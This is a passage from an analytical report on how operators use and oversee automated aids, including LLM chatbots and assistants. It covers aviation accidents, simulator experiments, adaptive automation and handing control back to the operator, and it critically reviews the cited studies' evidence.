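| Message display | It showed many messages in quick succession, none of which identified the airspeed problem | Reading them took time and mental capacity away from monitoring the flight path |
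| Stall warning | It stopped and restarted repeatedly while the aircraft was still stalled | This may have made it much harder for the captain to understand the situation when he returned |

Even the first entry in the middle column is partly a reconstruction. AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) notes that the flight recorder did not store what the flight director displayed, so investigators had to rebuild it from other data. The headline also goes further than the BEA, which wrote only that the bars "could have influenced" the pilot. Even if his movements matched the bars, that wouldn't prove he was looking at them. The BEA discusses several other reasons he might have pulled the nose up.

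The stall warning was confusing in a different way. Its software treated the measured angle of the wings as invalid when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and then stopped the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid again and the warning sounded, and when he raised it, the warning stopped. A person who judged each movement by whether the alarm stopped would have learned to raise the nose when he should have lowered it. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded to the warning by raising the nose. The BEA thought it was probably too late to recover the aircraft by the time the captain came back, so a better warning at that point might not have saved it.

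The message display had a simpler fault. The flight computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but the display showed the crew only the consequences, such as the autopilot disconnecting. A single message that the airspeed was unreliable would have been more useful than all the messages they saw. The BEA also suggested that an overview of the aircraft's angle of attack, energy and safe limits would probably help pilots understand a stall warning.

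These aids were only part of the explanation. The BEA also identified gaps in training, and found that crews in earlier incidents tended to treat stall warnings at cruising altitude as false. It therefore considered that other crews might well have failed to react to the first warning too.

### One sensor and several alerts

Two Boeing 737 MAX accidents show how one fault can produce several alerts that seem to be about different problems. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations because an American company had designed the aircraft.

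Each aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which the air met the wings. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right on the Lion Air flight, and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. The high readings triggered a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A high reading from one sensor was enough to trigger MCAS.

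According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the wrong reading also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the left and right airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The Ethiopian crew got a general caution alert as well. The pilots had to recognise, among all these signals, that the stabiliser was moving when it shouldn't, and switch off its electric motor.

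Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS movement, but its engineers produced the movement directly, without simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore felt the nose go down and saw the trim wheel turn, but the control column did not shake and they got no airspeed or altitude alerts. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem and act at once. The NTSB found that the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

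The flight recorders show when each alert came on and how the pilots moved the controls, but not whether the other alerts caused the delay. The NTSB noted that multiple alerts can increase workload, and that the crews did not immediately carry out the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Connecting the two is reasonable, but no crew faced the same MCAS fault without the alerts, so the accident crews cannot be compared with one that did. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the NTSB's chairman also stressed that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

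Another crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft with the same fault just before the accident. They noticed the nose-down movements, turned the stabiliser motor off, turned it on again, saw the problem return, and turned it off for the rest of the flight. They worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, although a single sensor had caused all three problems. So a crew could find the solution despite the alerts, but only after several unwanted movements and some experimenting.

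The NTSB recommended that designers consider how all the alerts a failure can produce affect pilots' ability to recognize the failure and respond to it. Researchers could test this in a simulator by giving some crews the faulty sensor with all its alerts and others only the unwanted movement.

### Asking a chatbot or reading a dashboard

Many companies now offer language models to retrieve information from industrial systems. An operator can type a question instead of searching through charts, but then has to read in sentences what a chart might show at a glance.

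Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, tested whether this makes the work harder. They gave 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries either a dashboard or a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, both using the same data from a simulated factory. The managers completed three tasks, each requiring them to find and combine more information than the last. The first was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

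| Task | Time: chatbot | Time: dashboard | Accuracy: chatbot | Accuracy: dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 seconds | 118 seconds | 93% | 86% |
| Medium | 209 seconds | 181 seconds | 87% | 83% |
| Hard | 380 seconds | 339 seconds | 47% | 50% |

The chatbot did best on the easy task, where a glance at a chart should have been enough. Figliè and colleagues suggest that chatbot users could start typing at once, while dashboard users first had to learn where everything was. An operator who has used the same dashboard for years would not have this problem, so the chatbot's advantage might disappear in a real control room. On the medium and hard tasks, chatbot users were slower on average, but these differences could be due to chance.

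The chatbot also lowered workload, measured with the unweighted NASA-TLX. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the advantage shrank from 1.74 on the easy task to 0.78 on the hard one. Some advantage remained on the hard task (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.26), although the researchers write in their discussion that it disappeared. Despite the lower workload, the managers were no more willing to base a decision on the chatbot alone than on the dashboard alone.

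Figliè and colleagues think the dashboard caught up because it kept many facts in view at once. Chatbot users had to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them, and could not easily see what an answer was based on. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the dashboard may have caught up because people had become better at using it by the third task.

The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that answers in words are always more work. It does not show whether chatbot users know less about the state of the factory, because nobody tested that and the data did not change during the tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot about energy consumption gets an answer to that question but may miss an overheating machine that they could have noticed on a dashboard. A test of situation awareness would have to include questions about things participants had no reason to ask the chatbot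 about.

### Following directions in a search

Reading is a greater burden when the situation keeps changing. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) tracked the eye movements of 13 people as they searched a simulated building for victims. The players could see only the area around them. They had to find keys for locked doors, avoid fire and tell real victims from decoys, while the victims' health declined with every move.

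Each person played three rounds of up to 15 minutes, two with a language model and one without. In the rounds with the model, they could press a key to get directions in a chat window, such as which way to go and whom to rescue first. Pressing the key also showed the victims' health for five seconds. Players gained 10 points for a healthy victim, lost 10 for a decoy, and lost 20 for a victim who had already died.

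With the model, players scored about 267 more points and rescued more victims per step, but they did not rescue significantly more victims in total. If they rescued about as many in fewer steps, they may have spent some of their time reading instead of moving.

Players looked less at the building and more at the chat window. The drop in time spent looking at the building was less than half as large for players the researchers classed as experts as it was for novices. Oveisi and Manjunatha conclude that experts kept checking the advice against the scene, while novices relied on it more passively. This is plausible, but an eye tracker can't show why someone is looking at something. The "experts" were participants who had done better on short tests of tracking moving objects and finding a letter among similar shapes, not rescue workers. With only 13 people split into two groups, a few unusual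 players could have produced the difference.

The comparison also can't separate the benefit of the directions from that of the health readings, because players without the model never saw the victims' health. A third version could show health as a coloured bar beside each victim, with no chat. If players did as well with the bars as with the chat, they could get the benefit without looking away from the building.

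The model had full access to the victims' health. The researchers did not include rounds with wrong advice, so it is unknown whether the players who looked away from the building would have noticed a bad instruction. The researchers also did not ask players to rate their workload, but the players' pupils varied more in size with the model's advice, which the researchers take as a sign of greater mental load or arousal.

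### A null result with drone pilots

Few experiments have measured what people who supervise several automated agents know about the state of the work. Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues at NASA came close in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, which tested an assistant for someone managing four drones over a wildfire. Ten certified drone pilots each flew four missions of about 15 minutes, two with the assistant and two without.

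The assistant showed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent chat messages when the score changed. Once the score reached 50, the assistant recommended an action, such as sending a drone back to base. On some missions, one drone's battery drained unusually fast. On the others, changing weather reduced visibility for all four drones.

Dulchinos and colleagues found no significant differences in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust between the conditions with and without the assistant. Average workload on the NASA-TLX was 20.9 with the assistant and 22.4 without it, and awareness on SART was 27.25 and 27.40, respectively. Yet the pilots tended to prefer having the assistant, and nine of the ten strongly agreed that it was useful for the mission.

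This looks like a case of users liking an aid that does nothing for them, but what they did in the missions suggests otherwise.

| Problem | Pilots who acted, without the assistant | Pilots who acted, with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Draining battery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reduced visibility | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Eight pilots dealt with the battery problem with the assistant but not without it, and none did the reverse. If the assistant made no difference, all eight changes would go in the same direction in only about one in 128 experiments. Despite the small sample, this is good evidence that the assistant helped pilots with the battery problem. The evidence for the weather problem is weaker, because five pilots changed in this way.

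The awareness ratings probably did not reflect this because most of the pilots without the assistant did not see that a battery was failing. They also had less to do than someone who noticed the problem and had to reroute two drones, which would keep their workload ratings down. Average response times have a similar limitation. For the weather problem, the average was 33.5 seconds with the assistant and 66.8 without it, but the second figure leaves out the five pilots who never responded.

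This null result is better evidence about the questionnaires than about the assistant. The experiment still can't show what the pilots would do if the assistant were wrong. The researchers had scripted its messages, and nine pilots followed its recommendations on both missions. The tenth acted before the recommendation arrived. The missions without the assistant don't show what happens when it misses something either, because the pilots knew they had to watch the batteries themselves.

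### Testing a new aid

To find out whether an aid will help, an organisation should compare the same operators, or similar ones, with and without it in the same situations. The aid should work properly in most trials, but in some it should give wrong advice and in others fail to respond when a response is needed. Here are invented results for an aid that proposes turns to air traffic controllers.

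| What the aid does | Share of conflicts in normal use | Resolved in time, without the aid | Resolved in time, with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives good advice | 97% | 90% | 98% |
| Gives wrong advice | 2% | 90% | 60% |
| Stays silent | 1% | 90% | 70% |

Without the aid, controllers would fail to resolve 1,000 of 10,000 conflicts in time. With it, they would fail to resolve 304: 194 where it gives good advice, 80 where it gives wrong advice and 30 where it stays silent. The aid clearly helps overall, but it makes controllers perform much worse when it fails. A test with only good advice would not have shown this. If a late response to wrong advice tends to be more dangerous than an ordinary late response, the organisation should give those 80 failures more weight.

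The conflicts need to be equally hard with and without the aid. An aid may fail mostly on unusual traffic, which controllers would also find difficult unaided. Giving a second group the same conflicts without the aid would show how much of the harm comes from the aid and how much from the traffic.

The 737 MAX accidents are a reason to simulate the original fault and everything it sets off, including alerts from other systems. Operators should have all their usual screens and procedures, because the combination of AI advice and procedures confused the students in the formaldehyde plant, which a test of the AI alone would not have revealed. The experimenters should count operators who never respond, and ask about the state of the process just before the aid fails.

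Surprise is harder to reproduce. After one failure, operators will look out for the next, so only the first one shows how they respond when they aren't expecting it. Each operator therefore provides one such result, and a small test can be falsely reassuring. If all $n$ operators catch the first failure, the share of operators in general who would miss it could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

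$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 26% for ten operators and 5% for 60. A plant with only a few crews can't reach 60 operators on its own, so companies that use the same aid would have to pool their results.

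## When the aid should step in and how it hands work back

An air traffic controller may have three aircraft at four in the morning and fifteen at eight, so help that is useful at eight can leave the controller with almost nothing to do at four. Designers can vary the amount of help with the workload. With adaptive support, the system decides when to add or remove help, and with adaptable support, the operator decides. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* also describes a mixed arrangement, in which the operator and the computer each suggest changes and approve the other's suggestions.

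Adaptive support began as a way to keep operators from having too little to do. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* traces it to studies showing that people monitored fully automated systems poorly, which led designers to give operators occasional small manual tasks. Designers now also use adaptive support to add help when operators have too much work.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies that compared varying support with fixed automation or manual work. With varying support, workload was about half a standard deviation lower and performance about a third of a standard deviation better. Awareness and responses to failures, which Johnson combined, improved by about 0.30 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). These averages are hard to interpret because they mix two comparisons. An aid can lower workload compared with manual work simply by doing some of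 the work, so only a comparison with fixed automation can show that varying the support was useful.

### From workload estimate to switch

An adaptive system repeatedly estimates the operator's workload, compares the estimate with a threshold, and adds or removes help. The estimate usually comes from one of three sources.

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Slow responses, missed events | The operator is already struggling when help arrives |
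| Task demands | Number of aircraft, an engine failure | The estimate is the same for a fresh expert and a tired trainee |
| Bodily signals | Brain activity, heart rate, pupil size | The signals are noisy and differ between people |

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* adds triggers that use computer models of the operator's thinking or combine several sources. In Johnson's review, triggers based on the operator's state produced the largest gains, while those based on performance produced the smallest and least consistent gains.

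Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used air traffic controllers' brain signals to trigger changes to their radar display. Twelve student controllers in Toulouse wore a cap of electrodes. Each first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic, and the software learned which brain rhythms distinguished the two for that student. It could then tell easy from hard about 75% of the time. During the main task, the software averaged its estimates over the last 30 seconds. When the average exceeded the student's personal threshold, the radar screen hid non-critical alarms and aircraft irrelevant to the sector, and highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was speaking.

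Averaging prevents a brief spike from triggering the aid, but it also delays the aid when workload stays high. Suppose the estimate jumps from 50 to 90 and the threshold is 70. The 30-second average doesn't reach 70 until 15 seconds later, and by then the controller may have missed a call.

The help came on more often in hard traffic, as intended, and students responded faster in the session with the help available (p = .045). Their own workload ratings were not significantly lower (p = .068). The screen never changed in the comparison session, so the experiment can't show whether students benefited from decluttering at the right moment or just from a less cluttered screen. A third group that got the same changes at random times would have shown whether using brain signals to time them helped.

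A loop with a single threshold can also switch too often. If the workload estimates are 68, 72, 69 and 73 and the threshold is 70, the help comes on, goes off and comes on again, although the workload has hardly changed. Designers can avoid this by using two thresholds, for example adding help above 75 and removing it only below 60. Removing help late is also useful because a period of high demand can keep affecting performance after the demand has fallen (*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 2026), so an operator whose screen has just gone quiet may not be ready for more work.

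Waiting for more evidence is another way to reduce switching. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, had students control the water levels in two reservoirs while also watching four gauges, which a computer could take over. The computer took over either as soon as performance passed a limit or only after performance had continued to decline for two more display updates. Waiting reduced the time in automation from about 57 updates per session to 45, while the share of gauge problems dealt with fell only from 93% to 92%.

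### A rule for operators of drone swarms

Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describes a rule that changes both the kind and the amount of help, using the four stages of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed. The operator supervises a swarm of drones searching map zones for hostile vehicles, reads messages about possible targets, and moves drones between zones. Software continuously estimates workload from the operator's physiology and behaviour.

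| Estimated workload | Stage of help | What the aid does |
|---|---|---|
| High | Acquiring information | Makes unread messages and zones without drones flash |
| Overload | Acquiring information | Continues the flashing |
| Overload | Analysing information | Reads a message and marks the possible target on the map |
| Overload | Selecting an action | Treats every empty zone as worth searching |
| Overload | Carrying out the action | Sends drones there, and does the inspection needed to lock onto a vehicle |

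Suppose a zone has no drones left. When the operator's workload is high, the zone flashes, and the operator decides whether to send more drones or delete the zone. When the operator is overloaded, the aid sends drones without asking. If the operator knows that the zone has already been searched thoroughly, this wastes drones, but an overloaded operator is unlikely to notice. When the workload estimate falls, the aid stops making these decisions, and the operator takes over a swarm whose layout is partly unfamiliar.

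The operator therefore receives the most automation when least able to follow it. The argument for the rule is that overloaded operators had already stopped doing many of these tasks, and searching a zone on a crude assumption may be better than not searching it at all. A designer could help the operator keep track by marking every drone the aid has moved and keeping a list of them on screen until the operator has looked at it. The aid could also begin with tasks that have little to do with the operator's current problem, since the operator needs to know less about those.

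Rauffet reports a test in which researchers compared the results of 24 participants who used the aid with those of an earlier experiment without it. Participants with the aid handled messages better, detected a larger share of the vehicles and spent less time at high workload. However, time at overload and the number of vehicles neutralised did not change significantly, and average workload did not fall. Rauffet attributes this to participants finding more targets and so having more to deal with. This is plausible, but the stronger help still had no clear effect on overload, the condition it was meant for. The researchers did not ask participants what they knew about the zones the aid had managed for them.

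### Who should do the switching

A system that switches control by itself spares the operator a decision, but it can leave them unsure who is doing what. Montgomery counted how often students tried to reset a gauge that the computer was already handling. When students did all the switching, they made this error on 1.4% of display updates during automation. The figure was 6.1% when the computer took the gauges over and students took them back, and 9.4% when the computer switched in both directions. In a second experiment, the computer signalled when to switch in each direction and the student pressed the key. The share of errors was then not significantly greater than when the computer took the gauges over but did not hand them back. Pressing the key probably helped students remember who was handling the gauges, although the two experiments also differed in how hard the main task was.

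Other comparisons disagree about which arrangement is better. Johnson cites experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident with adaptable support. Help triggered by poor performance sometimes made people more tired and anxious, perhaps because it felt like a reprimand. But in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues found that people who had to switch a tracking task themselves reported more workload and knew less about the gauge settings than people whose system switched it according to brain activity. Deciding when to get help adds work, as it did for some of the students who could choose how much of an aid's reasoning to see.

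### Army aviators with and without a say

At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested consent and transparency together in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They gave 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours, four tasks to do at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, following radio instructions, keeping a moving circle on a target and managing fuel. An aid could take over any of the tasks and did them about as well as a novice, with target scores of 80 to 85%. It estimated workload from the current combination of tasks, not from physiological measurements.

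Each pilot flew four ten-minute sessions. In the voluntary sessions, a switch changed colour to suggest handing over a task or taking it back, and the pilot decided whether to do so. In the forced sessions, the aid made the change and the pilot could not reverse it. In the transparent sessions, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds and let pilots adjust how the aid made its decisions. In the opaque sessions, pilots saw only the switches. The experimenters froze the simulator to test awareness with SAGAT.

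| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness: noticing (of 100) | 62 | 51 | 66 | 60 |
| Awareness: understanding (of 100) | 70 | 85 | 57 | 82 |
| Awareness: anticipating (of 100) | 21 | 36 | 72 | 54 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Looking time on the fuel task while the aid did it | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

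Pilots understood the situation much better when they controlled the switching. They also scored higher on the radio task, with 62 and 77 points in the voluntary sessions against 48 and 41 in the forced ones. However, one of the questions about understanding was which tasks had been automated in the previous round. A pilot who had pressed the switches would find that easy, so part of the gain is knowledge of the aid and not of the flight. Pilots were also slightly but significantly worse at noticing basic facts in the voluntary sessions, which the study's conclusions leave out.

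In the averages Vogl and colleagues published, multitasking efficiency and anticipation of events were higher with the transparent display than with the opaque one, and pilots rated their workload about the same in all four sessions. Vogl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that transparency raised workload, mainly by harming multitasking, and that opaque displays helped pilots anticipate events. The multitasking scores are easy to misread because the original table gives them a minus sign so that higher values mean more workload. Unless the published averages are wrong, the recommendation to make opaque displays the default has little support.

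Pilots' trust ratings did not differ significantly between the sessions, but when pilots had agreed to hand over the fuel task, they looked at it less while the aid was doing it. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-judged trust. However, an aid with a target score of 80% needs some watching, and the study did not test whether pilots who looked less would have missed a serious failure.

Operators also had no control over the switching in the forced sessions. The study therefore supports asking operators for consent over giving them no say, but it doesn't show how well a system would work if it switched by itself and let the operator switch back.

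### Taking the work back

When an air traffic controller takes back manual control from an aid that has been resolving conflicts, the controller needs to know where the aircraft are, how they are moving, which of the aid's instructions pilots have not yet carried out, and which conflicts the aid found but did not resolve. The controller needs all of this before planning the next few minutes.

Experiments with drivers suggest that this knowledge returns in stages. In 2017, Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed 34 people clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the scene. People's placement of the cars stopped improving after about 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' relative speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver can therefore be holding the wheel well before knowing which car is closing in. Plant operators may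 need much longer, since Bainbridge reported that they came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift.

In the air traffic control experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, one aid highlighted conflicts and a more automated aid resolved them. Students took an extra 12.1 seconds when the more automated aid missed a conflict, though students with either aid caught about the same share of the misses.

Students also rated their workload every three minutes on a ten-point scale. When a student's rating was one point above their own average, the odds that they would catch the aid's next miss fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who normally catches 80% of misses would then catch about 70%. A rule that gives overloaded operators the most automation would therefore give it to them when they are less likely to catch its failures. But the group's previous study found no effect of workload. The two studies also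 differed on trust: when students' trust in the aid rose, they responded more slowly in the previous study but caught more misses in the new one. Given these mixed results, self-ratings are not yet a dependable basis for deciding when an operator is fit to take over.

A short summary of what has happened can help operators recover faster from an interruption. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a brief replay and a timeline with marked events, both designed for drone operators returning from a distraction. In a 2014 experiment by Farzan Sasangohar, Stacey Scott and Mary Cummings, people supervising a simulated drone mission recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately when they had an interactive timeline. Cues alone did not have this effect in the convoy experiment by Jei and colleagues. A cue shows what needs attention now, while a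 timeline also shows how the situation came about. Neither experiment involved an aid that made decisions during the interruption, so a summary for operators taking work back from such an aid should list the aid's actions as well as events.

Advance warning helps if it leaves enough time. In a 2013 driving simulator study by Christian Gold and colleagues, people had either five or seven seconds' warning before they had to take over. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. A system can give such a warning only if it can predict when it will reach its limits, for example at the end of a mapped road, and it gives none if it fails without detecting the failure.

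Regular periods of manual work are meant to keep operators ready for that case. Montgomery cites a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people detected more engine faults when the system briefly returned the monitoring task to them than when the task stayed automated throughout. Montgomery's own experiments found essentially no advantage in having the system also respond when operators had too little work, but the sessions lasted less than ten minutes, which was probably too short for attention to fade. There is even less evidence on lasting skill, because only two of the studies in Johnson's review tested people's manual work afterwards. One found no difference between changing and fixed support, and the other found a slight decline after changing support.

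The timing of manual periods also matters. *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted driving, describes a system that could re-engage inattentive drivers by handing control back to them. On a motorway, this would put drivers in control when they are least prepared for it. A control room could instead schedule manual work for quiet periods and keep the aid running in the background as a check.

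Operators can also practise with an aid that fails. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had met failures of the aid during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but the researchers concluded that such training might not eliminate the risk of complacency. Telling operators that an aid can fail is easier, but operators who have caught a wrong diagnosis know what one looks like and which readings exposed it.

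### Deciding before seeing the aid's answer

An aid can also hold back its answer until the operator has made a first decision. The controller would choose a turn before seeing the one the aid proposes. The controller then still has to work out a solution from the traffic, and agreement is more informative because the two judgements were made separately. The operator's first decision also brings in facts the aid lacks. A pilot who has already rejected Hanover because of its traffic has a reason to question an aid that recommends it.

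A controller who decides before seeing the aid's answer takes as long as they would without the aid, plus the time to compare the two answers. The aid may still catch a mistake, but it no longer reduces the workload.

People may also stick with their first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI aid. Those who recorded a provisional judgement first were less likely to agree with the aid, whether or not it was right, and found its advice less useful. But they did not take longer, so recording a judgement first may add little time to work that already requires a careful look.

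Whether deciding before seeing the aid's advice helps depends on which advice people then reject. Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and deciding first makes people reject 10 more of every 100 answers, at the same rate whether the answers are right or wrong. They would lose nine correct answers and avoid one error. That is worthwhile only if the avoided error is more than nine times as serious as each error they introduce. If the additional answers they reject are mostly wrong, they avoid more errors than they introduce.

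There is some evidence that it helps to ask people for a decision before showing them an AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and other designs that make people think before they accept the advice. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Deciding first also doesn't fully prevent overreliance. Everyone in Srivastava and Feigh's experiment decided before seeing the aid's final answer, and they still often agreed with it when it was wrong.

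The method suits decisions that can wait, such as planning maintenance, better than urgent ones, such as resolving a conflict six minutes away. A control room could still use it for a sample of conflicts when traffic is quiet, which would give controllers manual practice and show whether they can still find a safe turn themselves. For emergencies, operators can do some of the thinking in advance, like the pilots who used continuous hints to plan an urgent landing before they needed one.
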